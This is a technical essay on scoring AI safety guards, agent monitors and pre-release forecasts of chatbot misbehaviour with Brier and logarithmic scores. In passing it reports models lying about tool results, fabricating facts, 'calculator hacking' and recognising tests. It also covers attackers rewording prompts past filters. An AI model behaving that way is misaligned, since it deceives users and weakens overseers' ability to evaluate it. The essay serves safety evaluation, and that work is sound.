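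Testing the guard on cases not used in training can give a tighter bound on its expected score. The Egida data include 196 such cases. By a standard formula that Lamb and colleagues also give, a score of 0.125 on 196 independent cases implies, with 95% confidence, an expected score of at most 0.19, far below the bound of 0.307 obtained from the training data. They also found that setting aside about 10% of the training cases gave tighter bounds than their method on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and that 1% was enough on Aegis. Their method has the advantage of leaving every labelled case available for training, which matters most when labels are scarce.

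#### What the guarantee assumes

The bound applies only while the model that writes the answers, its settings, its system prompt and the mix of prompts it receives stay the same. Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in BeaverTails, so the bound of 0.129 applies only to Alpaca-7B's answers to BeaverTails prompts. An operator can calculate a new bound for another chatbot by running the same guard on labelled answers from that chatbot.

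The method can handle attacks if future attacks come from the same distribution as those in the sample. Egida consists of attempts to trick models into harmful answers, and the bound computed on it covers more attempts of the same kind, but not new tricks invented by an attacker who has studied the guard.

The training cases must also be independent, so the bound would be too low if many of the 300,567 BeaverTails cases were answers to the same questions. Finally, the bound applies to error measured against the annotators' labels, so a guard can have a very low bound even if it misses a kind of harm that the annotators consistently overlook.

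#### What the bound implies for calibration

Lamb and colleagues present the bound as a guarantee of calibration as well as accuracy. Resolution never exceeds uncertainty, so the reliability term can't exceed the Brier score, and any upper bound on the score also applies to reliability.

This is a loose guarantee. A reliability term of 0.129 would allow a typical gap of 36 percentage points between predictions and frequencies, because 0.36² ≈ 0.13. For example, a guard that assigns 0.36 to every harmless answer and 0.64 to every harmful one has a Brier score of about 0.13, all of it from the reliability term. A perfectly calibrated guard could have the same score, and therefore the same bound, because it can't distinguish some harmful answers from harmless ones.

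Setting a tighter limit on the reliability term would require knowing how much of the Brier score would remain after perfect recalibration. If at least 0.10 remained on BeaverTails, the reliability term could be at most 0.029, which corresponds to a typical gap of 17 percentage points between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lamb and colleagues give the decomposition in an appendix but don't bound its terms separately.

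### Scoring against sampled probabilities

The guards described so far predict one label for a finished answer. ProbGuard, by Huang and colleagues, learns from 16 sampled continuations of an unfinished answer and predicts the share that CalibEval marks as unsafe. Its input includes the user's request and the 50 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. The sampled continuations are at most 512 tokens long, so the share excludes any harm that comes later.

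They also use these shares to calculate the Brier score. Suppose a partial answer has probability q of a harmful ending, and ProbGuard predicts p. A single ending has a variance of q(1 − q), the floor that no prediction can get below. The share of 16 independent endings has a variance of q(1 − q)/16. The expected squared differences are therefore

- against one outcome: (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
- against the share of 16: (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/16.

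The guard's own error, (p − q)², is the same in both scores, but the floor is only a sixteenth as large when the guard is scored against shares. Adding 15/16 of the average q(1 − q) converts a score against shares into an ordinary Brier score.

ProbGuard scored 0.0141 on ten-token partial answers from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to prompts from the PKU dataset. The best competing model, Qwen3Guard-stream, scored 0.1151. The table shows how this comparison changes under two assumptions about q(1 − q).

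| Scored against | ProbGuard | Qwen3Guard-stream | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 16 endings | 0.0141 | 0.1151 | 88% |
| One outcome, if q(1 − q) averages 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.162 | 62% |
| One outcome, if q(1 − q) averages 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.199 | 51% |

ProbGuard's lead is 0.101 in every row, because the floor cancels when both guards predict the same cases, but the percentage reduction shrinks as the floor rises. Huang and colleagues' headline result, an average reduction of 79.6% compared with the best rival, would shrink in the same way.

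Of the two values, 0.09 is better supported. Huang and colleagues checked how much the share changes with the number of continuations, using 128 as the reference. Shares computed from 16 continuations had a root-mean-square difference of 0.071 from the reference. If the 16 continuations were among the 128, the expected squared difference is q(1 − q) × (1/16 − 1/128), so q(1 − q) must average about 0.09. Their results for 8, 32 and 64 continuations give values from 0.08 to 0.09.

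Sampling also lets us estimate how far the guards are from q, which is impossible with a single outcome per case. With an average q(1 − q) of 0.09, the remaining floor is 0.09/16 ≈ 0.006. Subtracting it leaves 0.0085 for ProbGuard and 0.109 for Qwen3Guard-stream, which correspond to typical errors of 9 and 33 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours ProbGuard, because it learned from verdicts by the same judge that Huang and colleagues used to score it.

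That training seems to matter more than the extra information about alternative tokens. When Huang and colleagues trained a version that received only the tokens actually written, it scored 0.0159 on the same test, and its ECE was slightly better than the full version's, at 0.018 compared with 0.025. But on answers from another model, Llama 3, the full version was clearly better on both measures.

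Sampling more continuations would not correct the judge's mistakes. If CalibEval's error rates were the same for these continuations as for the answers in its own test, the judge would label about 6% of continuations unsafe for a partial answer that never led to harm, and 94% for one that always did. The correct shares are 0% and 100%, but a sample of 1,000 would only estimate the 6% and 94% more precisely.

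### Recalibrating with 60 cases

A guard for agents has to judge planned actions as well as text. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before it runs, using fixed rules and a predicted probability that the plan is unsafe. A logistic regression computes this probability from nine features, such as the number of steps and whether any of them deletes something. Hossain and colleagues recalibrated the probability on 60 cases and tested it on 128.

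| Recalibration | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| Platt scaling | 0.013 | 0.041 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.012 | 0.038 |

Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling partly because, they say, it had the lowest ECE, but in their results isotonic regression was slightly better on both measures. The differences are too small to matter. With 128 cases and a Brier score of 0.04, even a perfectly calibrated predictor would have an ECE of about 0.014 by chance if all predictions fell in one bin, and a higher ECE with several bins.

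They also give a sounder reason, which is that isotonic regression is more likely than Platt scaling to overfit with only 60 cases. The test might not reveal overfitting, because Hossain and colleagues generated all the plans from nine templates, and the test plans closely resemble those used for recalibration.

### Outcomes that nobody sees because the system stepped in

A guard that acts on its predictions can prevent the outcomes needed to score them. If the outcome is a label for a finished answer, people can still label the answer after the guard blocks it. But if the guard stops an answer after ten tokens, or stops an agent partway through a run, nobody sees how the answer or the run would have ended.

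Forecaster A gave 50 of 1,000 runs of the household agent a 60% chance of a violation. Without intervention, 35 of those 50 runs ended in a violation. Suppose the operator instead stops all 50 and calculates the scores from the remaining 950.

| Measure | All 1,000 runs | 950 runs that continued |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 10.0% | 6.8% |
| Brier score | 0.0676 | 0.0596 |
| Reliability | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
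| Resolution | 0.0230 | 0.0043 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0900 | 0.0637 |
| Brier skill score | 24.9% | 6.5% |

A's predictions haven't changed, but the Brier score improves because the remaining runs are easier to predict. Resolution falls by more than four-fifths because most of it came from the 50 stopped runs. The data now leave out A's most useful predictions, so someone who looked only at the skill score might conclude that A is hardly worth using.

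Counting the stopped runs as safe would be worse. The violation frequency after a prediction of 0.60 would then be zero, and the reliability term would rise to 0.018. A would appear to overestimate the risk because the interventions had worked. If the operator recalibrated A on these outcomes, the prediction for such runs would fall from 0.60 to 0, and the monitor would let the next dangerous runs continue.

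Researchers call the missing outcomes "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions as an example. Courts use risk scores to predict whether defendants would commit another crime or miss their trial, but they can observe this only for defendants who were released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example from child welfare, where some outcomes are known only for families that officials chose to investigate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a case closer to a guard model, in which the model's score determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The paper also accounts for how the choice of model can change later cases, as when users reword their requests to get past a filter.

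#### Calculating the possible range

The safest approach is to calculate the scores for every possible set of missing outcomes. Each stopped run would add 0.16 to A's total if it had ended in a violation and 0.36 if it had ended safely. The Brier score for all 1,000 runs must therefore be between 0.0646 and 0.0746.

This range is narrow, but resolution could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.045, and reliability from 0.0001 to 0.018, depending on how many of the 50 runs would have ended in a violation. We can't tell from the 950 observed runs whether A is excellent at identifying dangerous runs or barely able to identify them.

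#### Predicting the missing outcomes

A narrower answer requires assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) fits a model to the observed outcomes and uses its predictions to fill in the missing outcomes. In A's case, violations followed 4% of predictions of 0.05 and 22% of predictions of 0.20. A straight line through these two points gives 70% for a prediction of 0.60, which happens to be the true frequency. But the observed runs would be the same if the true frequency were 10%.

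*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires two conditions to get a single answer instead of a range. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether anyone sees the outcome must not depend on what the outcome is. A human reviewer who stops runs after noticing something that isn't in the records would violate this condition. Second, every type of case must have some chance of being observed.

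A guard with a fixed threshold satisfies the first condition if the records include its predictions, but it fails the second because it stops every case above the threshold. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data even when the records contain everything that influenced the decisions. Those corrections usually give more weight to observed cases that resemble the missing ones, but here there are no such cases.

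#### Letting some cases continue

The operator can collect some of the missing outcomes by letting a random sample of the stopped runs continue. If each of the 50 has a one-in-five chance of continuing, about ten will. Counting each of these runs five times gives an unbiased estimate of the total squared difference between prediction and outcome for all 50. The selection must be random and the operator must know each run's chance of continuing, but no assumption is needed about how the guard's predictions relate to the true risk.

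Continuing the runs would result in about seven violations, and the estimated frequency would still have a standard error of 14 percentage points. That may be acceptable if the violations are rude answers, but not if they are dangerous actions. For those, the operator could continue the runs in a simulator, if the agent behaves there as it would in the real kitchen.

Differences between decision-makers can provide similar data without deliberate experiments. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats these differences as an instrumental variable, which affects whether people see the outcome but not the outcome itself. Suppose an operator randomly assigned runs to two monitors, one that stops runs with predictions above 0.5 and one that stops runs with predictions above 0.8. The operator could then see what happens after a prediction of 0.60 in the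 runs assigned to the second monitor. The assignment has to be random or close to it, because otherwise the two monitors might receive runs with different risks. The outcomes of runs that both monitors would stop remain unknown.

#### Asking people what would have happened

De-Arteaga and colleagues use agreement among experts to fill some of the remaining gaps. If experts consistently make the same decision about a type of case, the method treats their shared judgement as the outcome. For stopped runs, this would mean recording a violation whenever reviewers agree that the run had to be stopped. The method assumes that experts who agree are right, so if reviewers share a mistaken fear, the data will include violations that would not have happened.

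*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses this problem in predicting neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. It uses experts' judgements of what would have happened to these patients, and evaluates them separately from patients with known outcomes. An operator could similarly report one Brier score for the 950 completed runs and another for reviewers' judgements of the 50 stopped ones. The second score would measure agreement with the reviewers, and averaging the two would hide which part of the result depends on their guesses.

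## Forecasting rare misbehaviour before a language model is released

A guard model judges one answer at a time, but a company deciding whether to release a new chatbot also needs to predict how often each kind of bad answer will occur once people use it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecasts these rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The most common kind occurred in 322 of every 100,000 answers, and the rarest in about 2. At such low rates, even very bad forecasts barely change the Brier score.

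### Simulating a deployment

Developers often test a new model on prompts chosen to provoke failures, so the failure rate in these tests doesn't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use. Models can also recognise many tests. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of each kind of standard test and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests.

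Their method reuses real conversations with an earlier model:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Let a grader, which is another language model with written instructions, label the answer for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of labelled answers as the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

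Eleven of the 20 categories concern content, such as hate, extremism, help with violent crime, and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning. An answer counts as a "fabricated fact", for example, if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

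The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, makes mistakes that affect both the forecast and the observed rate. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 answers. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 in the simulation and 10 in 100,000 in real use, the graded rates will be about 11 and 20 in 100,000, so a tenfold error will look like less than a twofold one.

### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The "previous-rate" baseline uses GPT-5.2's rate of misbehaviour as the forecast for GPT-5.4. The "Challenging Prompts" baseline uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. It covers only nine categories. For each one, it fits a line relating the logarithms of test results and real rates for three earlier models, then uses the line to convert GPT-5.4's test result into a forecast.

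Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of 2 and four more were within a factor of 4. The remaining forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 answers, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous-rate baseline had only 13 forecasts within a factor of 2, but its worst error was about fivefold.

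To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also let GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Differences between these simulated answers and the real ones must come from the simulated environment, for example tools that work differently. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real one perfectly, changes in what people asked would still have caused errors of up to about 2.5-fold.

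The simulation predicted the direction of change better than the Challenging Prompts did. It was right in 12 of the 13 cases in which a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, while the Challenging Prompts were right in 7. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the simulation also had a smaller error than the previous-rate baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from GPT-5.2, but in only 3 of the other 9. This split is unfair to the baseline, whose error in the first group is at least 1.5-fold by definition, and nobody knows before a release which categories belong to that group.

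Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold.

### Scoring a count

The main tests use the logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. For a predicted probability p, the logarithmic score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Lower is better, though some papers reverse the sign. If the event has probability q, stating p instead of q raises the expected score by

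q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

This is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the score is strictly proper.

A forecast for a category gives the same probability p to every answer. If K of N answers show the misbehaviour, and f = K/N, the average logarithmic score is

−[f ln p + (1 − f) ln(1 − p)].

The average above can also be derived from the binomial probability of K events in N independent cases, by taking its negative logarithm, dropping a term that doesn't depend on p, and dividing by N. Williams and colleagues chose this score because it matches the way they sampled the answers. They care most about forecasts that are wrong by a large factor, but they considered the ratio between forecast and observed rate unsuitable for statistical testing.

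By the same algebra as in Murphy's decomposition, the Brier score for this count is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

Only the first part depends on the forecast. For calculator hacking, the difference between the forecast and the observed rate is 0.000335, and its square is 0.00000011. The 21-fold error therefore makes the Brier score only 0.03% worse than if the forecast had equalled the observed rate, but it makes the logarithmic score 23% worse.

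### What an error costs when the event is rare

The table shows how much stating twice the true rate adds to each expected score.

| True rate | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.037 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0031 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00003 |

Forecasting twice the true rate raises the expected Brier penalty by the square of the true rate, and raises the expected logarithmic penalty by an amount roughly proportional to the true rate. In an average over categories, this error therefore counts a million times as much for a true rate of 0.1 as for a true rate of 0.0001 under the Brier score, and about 1,200 times as much under the logarithmic score.

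The GPT-5.4 forecasts show the effect in real data. The table gives each category's share of the total penalty for forecasting errors, calculated from the published rates for all 20 categories.

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Observed per 100,000 | Share of Brier cost | Share of logarithmic cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 76% | 45% |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 17% | 6% |
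| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 2% | 31% |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 0.9% | 6% |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.02% | 1% |

Two common kinds of dishonesty account for over 90% of the total penalty under the Brier score. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to calculator hacking, but the 3.5-fold error for extremism still makes up only 1% of the total logarithmic penalty.

Mixed sets of forecasting questions have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but states 50% for the other questions gets a Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster, who always states 5% for the rare events but improves the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15,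 gets a better overall score of about 0.099. The second forecaster can also get the better logarithmic score. If the improvement comes from sorting the 50% questions into equal groups with chances of 82% and 18%, the logarithmic scores are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second, a much smaller gap.

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster gives zero probability to something that can happen. If the true rate is 0.0001, forecasting zero instead raises the expected Brier score by 0.00000001, the same amount as forecasting 0.0002. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty becomes infinite the first time the event happens.

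A simulation may easily contain no examples of a rare misbehaviour. To avoid forecasting a probability of zero, Williams and colleagues add half an event to the count and one case to the total, a standard adjustment called Jeffreys smoothing. Zero events in 200,000 answers then gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000, and zero events in 10,000 gives 5 per 100,000. The penalty for missing a misbehaviour that never appeared in the simulation is therefore finite, but it depends on the size of the simulation and the choice of adjustment.

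### The preregistered tests

Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses in advance. The first two were that the simulation would get a better average logarithmic score than both the previous-rate baseline and the Challenging Prompts. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before any team member looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two errors in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. A p-value here is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if neither method were better.

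| Version | p-value against previous rate | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The corrected results don't support the first hypothesis. They favour the second, but Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

One of the errors, in a single category, was enough to reverse the result of the first comparison. Someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look much worse. Correcting the rate gave the baseline a better average than the simulation, and recalculating the scores from the published rates shows that this one number explains the whole change.

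The choice of score also affects the comparison with the Challenging Prompts. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories under both the logarithmic and Brier scores. A sign-flip test assumes that each category's difference was equally likely to favour either method, which gives 512 possible combinations of signs for nine categories. Under the logarithmic score, 24 of these combinations give an average difference at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual one, so p = 24/512 = 0.047. Under the Brier score, 132 do, so p = 0.26.

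The Brier result is weaker because one category, sexual content, contributes about three-quarters of the total size of the differences, so the nine categories provide little more evidence than one. The logarithmic score also gives substantial weight to non-violent wrongdoing, for which the Challenging Prompts forecast was 0.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 11.4.

### How many cases it takes

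The logarithmic score makes errors about rare events more visible in an average, but it can't make up for a lack of events. Suppose the true rate is q, one forecaster states q, and another states 2q. Under the Brier score, the correct forecaster leads if the observed rate is below 1.5q, halfway between the two forecasts. With n independent cases, the observed rate has a standard error of about √(q/n). For 1.5q to be two standard errors above q,

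0.5q = 2√(q/n), so n = 16/q.

Under the logarithmic score, the two forecasters tie when f ln 2 is about q, or at an observed rate f of about 1.44q. The margin is therefore 0.44q instead of 0.5q, and n is about 20/q. With either score, the test needs enough cases to produce about 16 to 20 events.

Detecting that a forecaster stated half the true rate takes even more cases, about 64/q under the Brier score and 52/q under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is therefore better at detecting understated rates, which are usually the more dangerous error in safety work.

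| True rate per 100,000 | Rate doubled: Brier | Rate doubled: logarithmic | Rate halved: Brier | Rate halved: logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,000 | 20,000 | 64,000 | 52,000 |
| 10 | 160,000 | 200,000 | 640,000 | 520,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 million | 2 million | 6.4 million | 5.2 million |

Williams and colleagues collected about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Even if these were independent, they would be enough to detect a halved forecast only for rates above about 7 to 9 per 100,000. Extremism, self-harm, reinforcing delusions and talk of being evaluated all had lower rates. Conversations from the same user are probably not independent, so the real limit is higher.

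*Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* compares two forecasts of a rare event, 0.001 and a third of that, over 10,000 cases. When the higher forecast is correct, a 95% confidence interval for the score difference shows it to be better 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast is correct, the figure is 15% under both scores. Nearly all the other intervals include zero, so neither forecast can be declared better.

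The third hypothesis has the same limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. At a rate of 2.86 per 100,000, they would expect 20 occurrences in 700,000 conversations and would be very unlikely to see fewer than ten. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, but this is weak evidence that rarer kinds are absent. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

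### Should forecasters of rare events stop using the Brier score?

Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argued that meteorologists should abandon the Brier score. His main example, given above in the discussion of Brier's score, is that stating 0 for a 10% hazard scores better than stating 25%. He thought the problem was worse for rarer events. If an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson considered the forecast of 0 a failure, because any occurrence of the event refutes it, and the forecast of 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt at estimating a very small probability.

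He admitted that this argument was an appeal to intuition, not a mathematical proof. He also limited it to people who don't yet know what decisions they will base on the forecasts, since those who do can compare forecasts by the results of those decisions. For everyone else, he recommended the likelihood, which is the probability a forecaster gave to the whole set of observed outcomes. It ranks forecasters in the same order as the logarithmic score.

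*Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) prefers the logarithmic score to the Brier score for rare events because the logarithmic score is more sensitive to small probabilities. Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the logarithmic score from three requirements: additivity, strict propriety and locality. A local score depends only on the probability given to what happened. Locality alone can't rule out the Brier score for yes-or-no events, though, because the probability of "no" is always one minus the probability of "yes".

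Hoessly defends the Brier score by pointing out that it always gives the better expected score to the forecast closer to the true probability. In Jewson's example, a forecast of 0 is closer to the true probability of 0.001 than a forecast of 0.0025 is, so the Brier score ranks them correctly by distance. Jewson thinks ratios matter more than distances. Both scores would rank an exactly correct forecast first, so the dispute is about how to rank forecasts that are wrong.

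Another defence of the Brier score is that one prediction can add at most 1 to the total, while the logarithmic score has no limit. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* reports the concern that a few observations can have too much influence on unbounded scores. Suppose a guard model gives each of 9,999 answers a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and 10 of them are. It gives one more answer a one-in-a-billion chance, and that answer is also harmful. That answer accounts for 21% of the total logarithmic score but 9% of the total Brier score.

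Whether the logarithmic score's penalty is too heavy depends on why the prediction disagreed with the label. If the answer was harmful, an operator would want a heavy penalty for near-certainty that it was safe. If a grader mislabelled a harmless answer, both scores penalise the guard for a correct prediction, but the logarithmic score does so far more heavily. Suppose a grader flags 1% of harmless answers, and one guard gives each of those answers a one-in-a-million probability of harm while another gives each 1%. The first guard's average Brier score is 0.0001 worse than the second's, and its average logarithmic score is 0.082 worse. Paleka and colleagues warn that forecasters can score better under such labelling errors by keeping their probabilities away from 0 and 1, and recommend reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together.

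### Giving rare harms more weight

The simplest remedy is to report a separate score for each category, so that readers can see a large error in a rare category that an average would hide. The scoring remains strictly proper because the best forecast for extremism doesn't depend on the forecast for harassment.

The number of categories in which a forecaster beats a baseline is not a strictly proper score. Suppose the baseline is 10 per 100,000 and a forecaster thinks the observed rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 30. The honest forecast, 20, beats the baseline if the observed rate is above 15, which happens with probability 75%. A forecast of 11 beats it if the rate is above 10.5, which happens with probability 97.5%. Williams and colleagues use such counts only descriptively.

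The ratio between forecast and observed rate has a similar flaw. Suppose the expected number of events in the sample is 0.1. About 90% of the time there will be no events, and smoothing will replace the zero with 0.5. A correct forecast will then appear five times too low, while one that is five times too high will appear correct.

A harm-weighted Brier score remains strictly proper if the weights are positive and fixed before the outcomes are known. The weights change how much each category contributes to the total, but not the best forecast for that category. If one event in a category does harm h, multiplying the category's Brier score by h² turns the squared error in the rate, (p − q)², into the squared error in expected harm, (hp − hq)². A category whose events are 100 times as harmful as another's would therefore get 10,000 times the weight.

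It is tempting to put the extra weight on missed events instead, for example by counting the squared error ten times whenever the event happens. This breaks propriety. With a weight of w on events that happen, the expected score is lowest at

p = wq/(wq + 1 − q).

If a squared-error score gives errors 10 times the weight when a hazard occurs, the best forecast for a 1% hazard is 9.2%. The weather and climate research centre CAWCR notes that deliberately forecasting a rare event too often may be justified when missing it has serious consequences, as with fog at airports, and that squared-error scores penalise this harshly. But an airport can get the same protection with a forecast of 1% by acting at a lower probability threshold.

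Weighting rare categories to count equally brings back the problem of having too few cases. If each Brier score is divided by the square of the previous model's rate, forecasting twice the true rate raises the expected score by about 1 in every category, as long as the rates haven't changed much. The score stays strictly proper because the divisor is known in advance. With 700,000 conversations, the standard error of this penalty is about 0.08 for a rate of 100 per 100,000, but 2.4 for a rate of 0.1 per 100,000. Random variation in the rarest categories could therefore dominate the total.

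To make sampling more informative, Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations include more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, and then correct for the oversampling. If risky conversations are 50 times as likely to enter the sample, each one gets a fiftieth of the weight in the estimated rate. The weights depend on the conversation and not on the answer, so a score that uses them is still strictly proper. The method works only if the developer can tell in advance which conversations are risky, and old conversations may not reveal failures that arise from a model's new abilities.

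## Forecasting questions that resolve only once

Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with 700,000 real conversations, but a question such as "Will an AI agent copy itself to a server outside its developer's control before the end of 2027?" will have only one outcome. One outcome is almost no evidence for or against a forecast of 20%, so researchers score each forecaster on many questions, which may have little in common.

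When each question resolves only once, calibration is a property of the forecaster's whole set of predictions. Suppose she gives 20% to 50 questions about AI incidents, elections, inflation and football, and 10 of the events happen. She is calibrated at 20%, but this only describes how she uses the number, not how often any particular kind of event happens. If 10 of the questions were about AI incidents and none of those happened, while 10 of the other 40 events did, her forecasts may have been too high for AI incidents, and the frequency for the whole group would not show this.

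### How wording changes the terms

When questions cover different kinds of events, even the base rate depends on their wording. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 unlikely events a 10% chance each, and 10 of them happen. If half of the questions had asked whether the event would *not* happen, she would have answered 90% to those, and the base rate would have been about 50% instead of 10%.

| | All ask "will it happen?" | Half ask "will it not happen?" |
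|---|---|---|
| Base rate of "yes" | 10% | 50% |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The forecaster knows the same amount in both cases, but her Brier skill score rises from 0% to 64%. Rewording can also change the reliability term, because it moves predictions into different groups.

One remedy is to code every question so that 1 means a departure from the status quo, which for AI incidents means that the incident happened. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that some questions have no obvious status quo answer, such as those whose possible answers are ranges of a stock index. They instead shuffle the order of each question's answers at random, calculate the terms, and average the results over many shuffles. Shuffling doesn't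 change the Brier score, but for yes-or-no questions it pushes the base rate towards 50%, which they call artificial. The terms can still help compare forecasters who answered the same questions, but a resolution of 0.16 may mean only that the forecaster could tell which answers were unlikely.

### Weighting long questions and mixed topics

Merkle and Hartman developed their method for ACE, a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US agency that funds intelligence research. Competitors updated their forecasts every day until a question closed. A question open for 100 days produced ten times as many forecasts as one open for 10 days, although each had only one outcome. ACE gave every question the same total weight, divided equally among the days it was open.

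Murphy's decomposition still works with unequal weights. If the weights add up to 1, the weighted Brier score is

Σ W_k(p_k − f_k)² − Σ W_k(f_k − r)² + r(1 − r).

Here W_k is the total weight of the forecasts in group k, f_k is the weighted frequency in that group, and r is the weighted frequency in the whole set.

Weights can also keep one topic from dominating the score. If a set has 80 questions about sport and 20 about AI incidents, each topic could get half of the total weight. The score then varies more by chance, because it depends heavily on 20 outcomes. If all the questions are about equally unpredictable, it varies as much as an ordinary average over 64 questions. Errors in one topic can also still hide errors in the other, so separate scores are better when each topic has enough questions.

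The table shows the terms for four systems that competed on 76 ACE questions. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.607 | 0.359 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.597 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.138 | 0.573 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.553 | 0.351 |

System 1 had the best resolution but the worst score, because it was the worst calibrated. System 4 was the best calibrated but had the lowest resolution. The systems differed about as much in reliability as in resolution.

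The resolution values are high partly because Merkle and Hartman added impossible answers to the ACE questions that had fewer than five possible answers, to match those that had five. Every system gave the added answers a probability of 0, which raised its resolution. Even a system that answered 50–50 on every two-answer question would have a resolution of about 0.3.

Merkle and Hartman give a 90% interval of 0.003 to 0.050 for the difference in resolution between systems 2 and 3. This interval comes from shuffling the answers to the same 76 questions, so it doesn't account for chance in how those questions turned out. Accounting for it would require resampling whole questions, which would probably widen the interval.

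### Published decompositions for language models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. They gave the models only the questions. They report the three terms of the decomposition for Anthropic's Claude Opus, probably version 4.6, in two groups of questions. The first group resolved by the end of 2024, so Opus might have learned the answers in training. The second resolved on or after 30 June 2025, so it mostly could not have learned them.

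| Term | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from 30 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| Resolution | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Uncertainty | 0.233 | 0.215 |
| Brier score | 0.207 | 0.193 |
| Brier skill score | 11% | 10% |

Opus got a better Brier score on the later questions only because their outcomes were less evenly balanced. Its resolution fell by slightly more than its calibration improved. Poor resolution is its main weakness. Perfect recalibration would lower the later score only from 0.193 to 0.181, while always predicting the base rate would score 0.215.

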